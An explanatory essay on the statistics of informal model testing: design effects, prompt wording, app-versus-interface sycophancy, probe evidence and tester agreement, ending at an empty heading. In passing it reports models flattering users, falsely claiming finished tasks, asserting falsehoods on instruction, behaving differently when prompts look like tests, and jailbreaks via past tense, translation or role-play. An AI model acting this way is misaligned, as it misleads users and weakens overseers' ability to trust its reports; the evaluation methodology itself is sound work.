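A tester who sends the bakery prompt a hundred times will know quite precisely how often the model gushes at that prompt, but much less about how often it gushes at people who want career advice, because they have tried a message from only one such person. The sample sizes given so far are for independent conversations, and few testers' conversations are independent. Testers tend to reuse a handful of favourite prompts, write new ones in their own style about subjects they know, and use whichever app they have open.

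### What a repeat is worth

A tester's results vary because the model's behaviour rate differs from prompt to prompt, and also because sampling makes replies to the same prompt differ. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within a prompt (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). If the tester sends $k$ prompts $m$ times each, the variance of the average result is

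$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only when the tester adds prompts.

The share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, $r = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, is also the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same behaviour rate, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same result. With $\sigma^2$ for the total variance, the formula becomes

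$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Without the square bracket, this would be the variance for $km$ independent conversations. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give as much information.

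If a behaviour appears in 30% of conversations on average, $r = 0.3$ means that the rate for a single prompt is typically about 25 percentage points above or below that average. The following shows how much information a hundred conversations then provide.

| Prompts | Replies to each | Design effect | Worth in independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 |
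| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose the tester sees the behaviour in 30 of the 100 conversations. If each conversation came from a different prompt, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%. If the 100 conversations came from five prompts, the range is roughly 13% to 55%. Repeating the five prompts more times would barely narrow that range, because the effective sample size can never exceed $k/r$, which is about 17 independent conversations for five prompts with $r = 0.3$.

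Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the case for applying this correction to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that works directly from the scores and needs no separate estimate of $r$:

$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = SE^2_{\text{naive}} + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{related pairs}} d_i\, d_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the overall average. The sum runs over every pair of questions from the same group. When two related questions both score above average, or both below, $d_i\, d_j$ is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the naive one, so the questions carried roughly a ninth of the information that the same number of unrelated questions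 would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

Miller also calculated how much repeated answers help when the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes $r$ one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds, and the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from repeated answers "prediction variance" and the variance from the choice of questions "data variance".

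Some testers lower the temperature to get a cleaner result. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and repeating the questions can average away the rest of the total variance of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't help. The results look steadier, but they are no better as a guide to other questions.

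### How alike the replies to one prompt are

For a yes-or-no behaviour, a tester can estimate $r$ from a small pilot:

$$r = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is how often two replies to the same prompt disagree, and $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often replies to two different prompts disagree. If these are 28% and 40%, $r$ is 0.3.

Published values for the correlation between replies to the same question vary widely. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions such as "Who's the best estate agent in this city?" and recorded whether each reply named a person. Each model answered each question five times, giving 20 replies per question. The correlation was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

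Nine of the study's questions existed in both English and a local language. The English versions got a named person in 36.7% of replies, and the local versions in 15.6%. If the 180 replies in each language had been independent, chance would produce a gap that wide only a few times in a million. But the replies came from only nine questions in each language, and after correcting for this, Żatuchin put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 7.4%. The effect of language is probably real, but the study could not settle it, and running the same nine questions again would not have helped much.

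The correlation also depends on what the tester is looking for. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models that each answered ten prompts 100 times. All ten prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the model gave. Differences between repeated replies explained 11% and 34%, respectively. For a tester using a single model, differences between models don't matter, and the remaining figures imply an $r$ of about 0.8 for originality and 0.3 for the number of ideas. A hundred replies from five prompts would then give about as much information as six independent replies on originality and 15 on the number of ideas.

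Some of the ten prompts Haase and colleagues used told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, while others only changed the phrasing or added typing errors. Much of the variance in originality may therefore come from instructions that were meant to change it. They measured how much a model's originality depends on what people ask for, which is broader than prompt sensitivity.

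The correlation can be higher still when a model judges answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven small and medium-sized open models judge ten times whether each answer in a set matched a reference answer. On the balanced half of the test, the correlation between a model's verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again, so a tester who asks it to check the same answer in ten fresh chats learns little more than they would from one.

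How a tester should divide their time depends on $r$ and on how long it takes to write a prompt. If writing a prompt takes $a$ minutes, and running it and reading a reply takes $b$ minutes, the best number of replies per prompt is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If a prompt takes four minutes to write, a reply takes one minute to read, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of $r = 0.3$, three replies per prompt is best. In two hours, a tester could try 17 prompts with three replies each, worth about 32 independent conversations. Twenty-four prompts with one reply each would be worth 24, and five prompts with 20 replies each only 15. If $r$ is 0.8, one reply per prompt is best.

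A few repeats are also useful for finding out what the model usually does with a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies to each of a set of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, at various temperatures, and recorded whether the model refused. A single reply matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95% of the time.

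### Prompts that share an origin

Prompts can also be related. A tester who thinks a model flatters might write ten business plans of varying silliness in the same format and tone. These are closer to one prompt than to ten unrelated ones. Safety test suites have the same weakness because their prompts often come from a modest number of templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the suite's effective sample size is 29% of its number of prompts.

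Testing only a few prompts is most misleading when the tester finds no problem. If a model flatters every time on one prompt in ten and never on the others, a tester who sends five randomly chosen prompts 20 times each has a 59% chance of seeing no flattery in 100 conversations. With 100 different prompts sent once each, the chance is about 0.003%.

Experienced testers often work adaptively, writing each prompt to follow up an odd phrase in the last reply. Kaur argues that someone who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person, or at least without anything carried over from the first. Kaur thinks counting each probe separately is the most likely way to misuse these statistics in the evaluator's favour. Adaptive probing can be very effective at finding a fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs, because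 the share of probes that show it depends on how well the tester steers towards it.

Companies' own reports can be unclear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 stated that, for four of 328 held-out prompts, the model's response was more harmful than a stock refusal. That is 1.2%, and the true share of such prompts is probably between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card did not give the number of harmful ones. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad. Readers therefore cannot work out the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

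### Different words for the same request

A tester who gets the same result from a prompt three times running will usually feel that they have confirmed it. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested whether such results hold when the wording changes. Riasat gave ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene measurements and had each select genes from it ten times per prompt. The selections hardly changed between runs of the same prompt. But when two prompts asked for the top 20 genes in slightly different words, Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes, while ChatGPT's shared about 17 and Claude's were identical.

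One of the two prompts put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so Gemini may have responded to a real difference between the requests, as Riasat acknowledges. The experiment used only one pair of wordings and one table, so we can't tell from it how common such shifts are. It does show that a consistent result can be wrong. On another task with the same table, Claude returned 20 gene names that were not in the table in every run.

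*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of wording from that of sampling. Four models answered 402 questions, each in seven wordings with the same meaning, five times per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for variation. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers differed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. By the pilot formula above, wording accounts for about 62% of the variation in that model's correctness on a given question.

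Faghih and colleagues also compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Changing the wording raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A tester who only repeats a prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how dependable it is for people who phrase things differently. Someone testing whether a model can do a task at all should reword a failed prompt before concluding that the model can't do the task.

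A benchmark's original wording can also give a misleading result. In a larger comparison of about 20 models per test, the original wording of a TruthfulQA question gave the opposite result to most of its rewordings in a median of 15.3% of cases. The same presumably applies to a tester's favourite prompts, which are also single wordings that someone happened to choose.

Several earlier papers had reported much larger effects, with a model's overall score rising or falling by tens of points when researchers changed the format of the question. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this came from the scoring. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results with two methods. The traditional, rigid method compares the probabilities of the listed options for multiple-choice questions, and looks for an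 answer in an expected form for other questions. The second method used a language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics test where the rigid method could recognise equivalent expressions.

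This strong result is some comfort to testers. A person reading a reply will recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, so the most alarming figures in the literature don't apply to vibe checks. But Hua and colleagues measured averages over whole benchmarks, which can stay constant while individual answers change in both directions. When they had human graders check answers from the six benchmarks, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates for 73% of questions, so at least one template changed the result for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the verdict stayed the same for only 52%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports that a model's overall accuracy can mask unstable answers. This instability affects a tester judging individual answers to ten prompts much more than it affects a benchmark with thousands of questions.

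*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rephrasing the instructions to a judging model can also change the scores it gives and even reverse the ranking of the models it compares. Judges were stable only when they had two options. Hua and colleagues asked their judge a yes-or-no question, whether an answer matched the correct one, so their conclusion is fairly safe from this criticism. The criticism is stronger where a model judges style or helpfulness on a scale.

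Testers also form opinions about which wording works best with a model. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried 20 prompts with three small open models on two benchmarks, and ranked the prompts by accuracy on random sets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. With Qwen2.5-7B and sets of 200 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, but the same prompt came first on two sets only 10% of the time. With Mistral-7B, five sets of 200 questions produced five different winners. Du and colleagues found that the clearly poor prompts were easy to identify and that the order of the good ones was mostly noise. A tester's advice to avoid a certain phrasing is therefore more credible than a claim to have found the best one.

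These experiments add a layer to the variance formula. If a tester takes $q$ requests, writes each in $v$ wordings and collects $m$ replies to each wording, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{request}}^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{qv} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}{qvm}$$

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly splits measurement error into terms for items, prompt variants and replications. New requests reduce all three terms, rewordings reduce only the last two, and repeats reduce only the last. Someone who writes 100 different requests and sends each once therefore averages over topic, wording and chance at the same time.

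### Other people's requests

The formulas treat a tester's prompts as a random sample of the conversations the tester wants to describe. This is never true, and writing more prompts of the same kind does not fix it. Kaur makes the general point that clean test results, however many, put no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless something links the test prompts to those of ordinary users.

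Professionally written prompts can be just as narrow. Kaur compared two well-known safety suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that users had sent to chatbots. Prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This may be intentional, since the suites imitate attacks rather than everyday use, but it means that a model's results on them cover only a small part of what people ask.

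The topic of a prompt can by itself make a behavior several times more common. In Żatuchin's study, models named a person in 35.4% of replies about estate agents and 9.1% of replies about insurance brokers. A tester who asked only about estate agents would have reported a very different rate from one who asked only about insurance brokers.

Itzhak and colleagues, whose survey of vibe-testing appeared earlier, also tested how much results depend on who is asking. They took 100 problems from each of two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and invented four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile described how that person would phrase a request and how much they cared about qualities such as clarity and tone. A language model rewrote every problem as each user might phrase it. As a control, they used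 neutral rewordings that added only phrases like "Perform the following task".

Two models then answered each version. If only one produced code that passed the exercise's tests, that model won. Otherwise, up to three language models judged which reply suited the profile better. The table gives the share of MBPP+ comparisons that the first model in each pair won, first with the original prompts and then with the personalised ones.

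| Pair | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma-3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

The preferred model clearly changed in five of the 16 cases. GPT-5.1 went from losing to winning for the beginner and the intermediate learner, against both of its opponents, and Qwen3-32B did so for the advanced developer. The neutral rewordings moved the win rate by at most eight points. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that, averaged over a hundred problems, rephrasing a request mattered little, while adding information about the person making it mattered a lot.

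Itzhak and colleagues suggest a reason after reading some of the replies. GPT-5.1 tended to answer the bare exercises briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like explanations, which the judges preferred when choosing for a beginner. But when a beginner asked for explanations in the prompt, GPT-5.1 provided them. If they are right, a tester who pastes in bare exercises and imagines which answers a student would like could recommend the wrong model for students.

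The users, however, were simulated. Language models wrote the personalised prompts and judged the replies, and GPT-5.1 did both even when it was one of the models being compared. Using Qwen3-32B to write the prompts gave mostly similar trends, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.1 favoured prompts it had written. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgments. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalised prompts, where the sample contained only eight comparisons. The reversals depend on the judgments of personalised prompts. These prompts also differed from the originals in length, context and constraints at the same time. The experiment is good evidence that a verdict can depend on who is asking, but weak evidence about which model real beginners would prefer.

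### The chat window and the programming interface

The public uses a model through its chat app, while the programming interface lets software send requests to the same model directly, usually without the app's system prompt. Researchers and many expert testers prefer the programming interface because it is easier to automate and control. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters) reports that 96% of 113 earlier studies of sycophancy relied mainly on the programming interface.

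Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two ways, using material from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, another model judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of the situation. For another 1,000 conflicts, each model was given the story once from each side and counted as morally sycophantic if it absolved both parties.

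Taking all four measures together, three of the models were more sycophantic in the chat app.

| Model | Chat app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek had the largest difference in the study, but its overall figure doesn't show it. It absolved both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface and 43.0% through the app, while it softened criticism slightly more often in the app. ChatGPT's rate of moral sycophancy, by contrast, was 24 points higher in the app. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction when moving from one interface to the other, even for a single model.

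Random variation in the apps' replies does not explain these results. Klem and Peters sent every prompt to the apps three times, in fresh conversations, and repeated the analysis with each set of replies. Fifteen of the 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion every time. Individual replies were less consistent. On the three measures that relied on a judge, all three replies received the same verdict in 76% of cases.

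The study doesn't identify which feature of the apps caused the difference. The companies may also have changed their apps since, and some of the softened criticism may have been ordinary politeness. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which counted open praise in simulated 20-turn conversations, found GPT-4o more sycophantic through the programming interface than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 about the same in both. The gap between app and programming interface seems to depend on the model, the kind of flattery and possibly the length of the conversation.

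Using more prompts will not average out a difference between the programming interface and the app, because every conversation through the interface shares it. With 1,000 varied prompts, a tester could have accurately estimated that DeepSeek absolved both sides more than 80% of the time through the interface, but that figure would still have been nearly double what people saw in the app.

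## Can a hundred well-chosen conversations tell more than thousands of similar ones?

They can, if models with a trait answer the questions differently from models without it and the tester knows roughly how both kinds would answer. Experienced testers are often good at finding revealing questions, but they are less often sure how a model without the trait would answer them.

Amanda Askell, who has a background in philosophy and works on Claude's character at Anthropic, suggested in November 2024 that a hundred "really well-selected" questions to a language model might be more useful than thousands that differ only slightly. She said each interaction is often "quite high information" and predicts how other interactions will go. Lex Fridman, who interviewed her, had heard that she had probably talked with Claude more than anyone else at the company. Her remarks are in the Lex Fridman Podcast's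 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, which includes her part of the episode.

Askell sends a message, changes it and checks how the reply changes, because she wants to map every kind of interaction a person could have with the model. When she writes instructions, she looks for a case in which she would misunderstand them herself, and tries it on the model. Many models write something short, rhyming and bland when asked for a poem about the sun. Askell tells Claude at length that this is its chance to be fully creative, and she finds the poems much better.

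Effective sample size explains part of Askell's claim. A thousand close variants of one question can provide only about as much information as three independent conversations, so a hundred different questions would be better even if the tester picked them at random. Askell also thinks that choosing questions well adds information, and that a reply in one situation predicts replies in others.

### Whether one reply predicts others

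Askell's argument assumes that behaviours group into traits, so that a flattering reply about a bakery is also evidence about how the model will respond to a bad poem. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two behaviours correlate across models. Suppose a model's rate of flattery about business plans is two standard deviations above average. If flattery about plans and flattery about poems have a correlation of 0.7, the best guess is that the model is 1.4 standard deviations above average for poems too. If the correlation is 0.2, the best guess is 0.4, and knowing about the plans reduces the uncertainty about the poems by only 2%. These figures assume that the tester knows the model's rate for business plans, and a single reply is much weaker evidence.

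Habits of style do seem to carry over. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff report that the model writes densely, as if readers shared its context, both in conversation and in code comments. They also found that it tried to end conversations earlier than they expected. When Anthropic had pairs of instances talk for 30 turns with no task, 55% of the exchanges ended in circular discussion of the instances' inability to end the conversation.

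Honesty seems to depend more on the situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when a system prompt told it to assert something false and apparently harmless, it complied more often than other recent Claude models. A tester who saw it admit to unfinished work and concluded that it was honest in general would have been wrong about the second situation.

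Measures of sycophancy can conflict in the same way. Klem and Peters found DeepSeek more sycophantic in its app by one measure and through the programming interface by another.

Kaur distinguishes a model that has learned to avoid a kind of harm from one that has learned to refuse particular wordings. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A model's refusal of the plain request is therefore only modest evidence that it would refuse the disguised versions.

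The best evidence for a general trait is that scores on different measures often improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, adherence to Claude's constitution and many measures of cooperation with misuse. The exceptions included ignoring explicit constraints and a condescending tone. However, one judge model scored each transcript on several dozen measures, so a generally good transcript may have raised several scores at once. The evidence also comes from only a few models, most of them from one company. It suggests that one conversation is a better guide to a model's manner elsewhere than to its honesty.

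### What makes a question well chosen

Kaur's paper on red-team evaluations supplies a way to measure a probe, meaning a prompt or a whole line of questioning that a tester uses to bring out a behaviour. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the probe draws the behaviour from a model that has the problem, and $q_0$ the chance that it draws the behaviour from a model that doesn't. If the probe draws nothing, the evidence against the problem is

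$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. For example, a probe might work on 90% of attempts against a flattering model and 10% of attempts against an ordinary one. It would then fail 10% of the time with the flatterer and 90% of the time with the ordinary model. One failure favours the ordinary model by 9 to 1, which is 3.17 bits.

Kaur compares this with a fixed set of prompts that get a harmful reply from the riskier model one time in 1,000 and from the safer one one time in 2,000. Each harmless reply provides about 0.0007 bits of evidence, so it takes roughly 4,400 of them to match the single failed probe. If the safer model never gave a harmful reply, about 2,200 would be enough.

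When the probe does draw the behaviour, the odds shift by $q_1/q_0$ in the other direction. The rates below are all invented for illustration.

| Rate with the problem | Rate without it | If the behaviour appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for the problem | 9 to 1 against |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |
| 90% | 90% | no evidence | no evidence |
| 30% | 1% | 30 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 against |
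| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2 to 1 for | 1.0005 to 1 against |

Three rows of the table have the same 90% rate, but the evidence they provide ranges from strong to none. Kaur therefore objects to using attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a red team gets a harmful reply, to measure how good a probe is. Five failed attempts with the 90% and 85% probe provide 2.92 bits of evidence in total, less than one failed attempt with the 90% and 10% probe. A tester who recommends a prompt because it "always" makes a model flatter has given only one of the two rates needed to judge it.

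The fourth row is the kind of question a good tester might ask to catch a particular fault. It usually misses the fault, so a clean reply means little, but a reply that shows the fault is strong evidence because ordinary models almost never give one.

A hundred moderately informative questions can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose each one gets a flattering reply 30% of the time from a flatterer and 15% of the time from an ordinary model. If the model is a flatterer, each reply provides about 0.1 bits of evidence on average, and a hundred independent replies would typically favour the right conclusion by more than 1,000 to 1. A thousand close variants of one question, equivalent to about three independent replies, would favour it by about 1.3 to 1. This calculation illustrates Askell's claim, and it depends on her assumption about traits, because the flatterer has to flatter more across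 all hundred questions.

Kaur's comparison between one probe and 4,400 prompts overstates the probe's advantage. An adaptive campaign may take a skilled person an afternoon, while software can send and score thousands of prompts in much less time. The 90% and 10% rates are also assumptions, and a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor in ordinary use might misbehave just as easily under a determined tester.

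### How probing goes wrong

Testers rarely know the two rates. To measure $q_1$, a tester needs a reference model known to have the problem. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their probes succeed on them. An outside tester interested in flattery could write a system prompt that tells a model to flatter, but that model may flatter more crudely than one whose training went wrong, and so be easier to catch.

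$q_0$ is harder to measure because it requires a model that is known to be fine. Someone who has put the same question to a dozen earlier models has a rough sense of it, which is probably the main advantage of long experience, but counting is still worthwhile. If a probe draws flattery on nine of ten attempts with a flattering reference model and one of ten with an ordinary one, the true rates could be as close as 60% and 40% or as far apart as 98% and 2%. A failed probe could then be worth anywhere from 1.5 to 1 up to about 55 to 1. With 50 attempts on each model and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 4 to 1 and 22 to 1. If a tester can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, Kaur recommends using that limit, since it understates what a failed probe is worth.

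Even if the probe's success rate on the reference model was measured well, the probe will work less often than that rate predicts on a new model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. A clean result will then be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

A tester who follows up each reply can also lead a model into the behaviour. Suppose an ordinary model has a 5% chance of flattering in any one turn and a flatterer has a 30% chance. Flattery in reply to a single message then favours the flatterer by 6 to 1. If the tester keeps going for up to 20 turns until flattery appears, and the turns are independent, the ordinary model will flatter 64% of the time and the flatterer almost always, so seeing flattery favours the flatterer by only about 1.6 to 1. If no flattery appears in 20 turns, the evidence favours the ordinary model by about 450 to 1.

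The turns in a real conversation are not independent, because the tester's follow-ups steer the model. One Anthropic user pointed out to Mythos Preview that it kept trying to end conversations. The model then gave a reply that stopped mid-sentence, and when the user asked whether something had cut it off, it said this was intentional. The exchange illustrates the habit vividly, but it is very weak evidence of how the model behaves with people who haven't noticed the habit, because this user had just pointed it out.

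Testers also try many ideas and report the one that worked, which misleads readers in the same way as watching for many traits at once. If each probe draws something odd from an ordinary model 10% of the time, a tester who tries 20 unrelated probes has an 88% chance of at least one success. Readers who see only the successful probe will take it for evidence of 9 to 1.

Fresh prompts and a reference model deal with most of this. Suppose a tester suspects, after a long conversation, that a new model praises any plan the user has already committed to. The tester writes the suspicion down, and a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation writes ten new messages in which users describe plans they have committed to. They send each message once, in a new chat, to the new model and to an older one. The new model might praise nine of the plans and the older one two. A gap that wide would arise by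 chance only about once in 200 such tests if the models were equally prone to praise. If both models praise nine, the prompts draw praise from models in general, and the tester has learned nothing specific to the new one.

Starting new chats removes whatever the long conversation did to the model, and collecting new replies removes the advantage of having picked the best of 20 ideas. The older model provides an estimate of $q_0$. The tester's skill matters so much because the whole check takes 20 conversations, and a good hunch produces a difference large enough to show up in that many. The result will still apply only to people who have committed to a plan.

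When Claude makes a mistake, Askell sometimes asks it why, though she acknowledges that the explanation may not be accurate. She may then ask for an instruction that would have prevented the mistake, and she often tries it in a new conversation.

Anthropic runs a large automated version of skilled probing before releases. For Opus 5, it started with about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most written by hand, and used each one twice. Another model played the investigator, and could set the system prompt, act as the user, and rewind or restart the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scored the results. Anthropic ran the same audit on earlier models, and warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. If the two runs of a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,200 sessions give about as much information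 as 2,460 independent ones, far more than two runs each of a few favourite probes would give.

The audit can still miss problems that its scenarios don't cover. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its findings on Opus 5, and the review pointed to thin coverage of situations in which a model directs other AI agents. Internal reports had suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them.

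### Anthropic's "Impressions" chapter

Anthropic first gave staff impressions their own chapter in the Mythos Preview card of April 2026. The company explained that regular users know each model has a character, and that formal evaluations often miss its subtler aspects. It called the chapter experimental and asked readers to treat the observations as illustrative, meaning they should not count as evidence for or against the formal evaluations.

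That caution applies to the card's anecdotes, which include quotations that staff enjoyed, jokes from an internal chat channel, and the observation that the model brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. A day after publication, Anthropic removed one quotation presented as an example of Mythos Preview because it had come from the older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Comparison with a reference model guards against this kind of mistake.

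Other parts of the chapter report proper measurements, and for these the caveat understates their reliability. For each model it compared, Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, using different phrasings of one instruction. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. A gap that wide would probably have shown up in ten conversations per model. The 200 conversations resemble the near-identical ones that Askell considers less informative, and few users will ever set up two copies of a model to talk to each other, but in that situation the difference between the models is clear.

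The chapter also mixes the two kinds of evidence in one comparison. Testers had sent earlier models the word "hi" over and over, in what Anthropic calls anecdotal one-off tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 threatened to stop responding, then replied "[No response]". Claude Opus 4 listed a fun fact for each number. Anthropic first studied this behaviour at scale with Mythos Preview, and found a fairly consistent pattern of about seven turns of confusion, followed by stories or games that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. The description of Mythos Preview is therefore well supported, but the contrast with its predecessors depends on single tests of each earlier model.

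Anthropic dropped the chapter in two later cards, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June. Both keep a short subsection on casual reports related to alignment. The public could try Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's main reason for the chapter no longer applied.

The "Informal reports" subsection of the July card for Opus 5 lists complaints from people who tried the model before release. Internal users reported overconfident claims followed by theatrical retractions, and a condescending tone, especially in earlier versions. External users noticed that it sometimes did less than they had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this feedback did not match the trends it found when it tried to measure the same things, although the two agreed overall. The automated audit did find slightly more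 condescension. The September card for Fable 5.1 has no heading for informal reports, and its section on pilot use covers automated monitoring and one incident from external testing.

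## Do experienced testers agree with one another?

Experienced testers agree fairly well on concrete questions, such as whether a reply gives advice, but often agree poorly on whether a reply is good. Two testers can give different verdicts on a model because they saw different replies or because they judged similar replies differently. Holding more conversations helps in the first case, but not when the testers disagree about what counts as flattery.

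### Ten conversations each

Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of conversations, and two testers with identical standards each hold ten conversations with it. Each tester has a 37.6% chance of seeing flattery at most once and a 32.2% chance of seeing it three or more times. The chance that one tester sees it at most once and the other at least three times is 2 × 0.376 × 0.322, or 24%. About a quarter of such pairs would therefore seem to disagree in their reports, even though they would have judged every reply the same way.

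With 100 conversations each, the equivalent split (at most ten against at least 30) would happen to about one pair in 8,000. But this assumes that the conversations are independent, and testers reuse their favourite prompts. If each tester sends a single prompt of their own ten times, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of the ten-conversation split rises from 24% to about 36%. (This figure assumes that behaviour rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common choice.) Sending the same two prompts more times would hardly reduce that chance.

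The easiest way to find out why two testers disagree is to have each rate the replies the other collected, without seeing the other's verdicts. If their ratings match reply by reply, the disagreement came from chance or from the prompts. If the ratings differ, the testers have different standards, and more conversations with the model won't resolve the disagreement. A company that collects only its testers' written summaries can't make this check.

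### How to measure agreement

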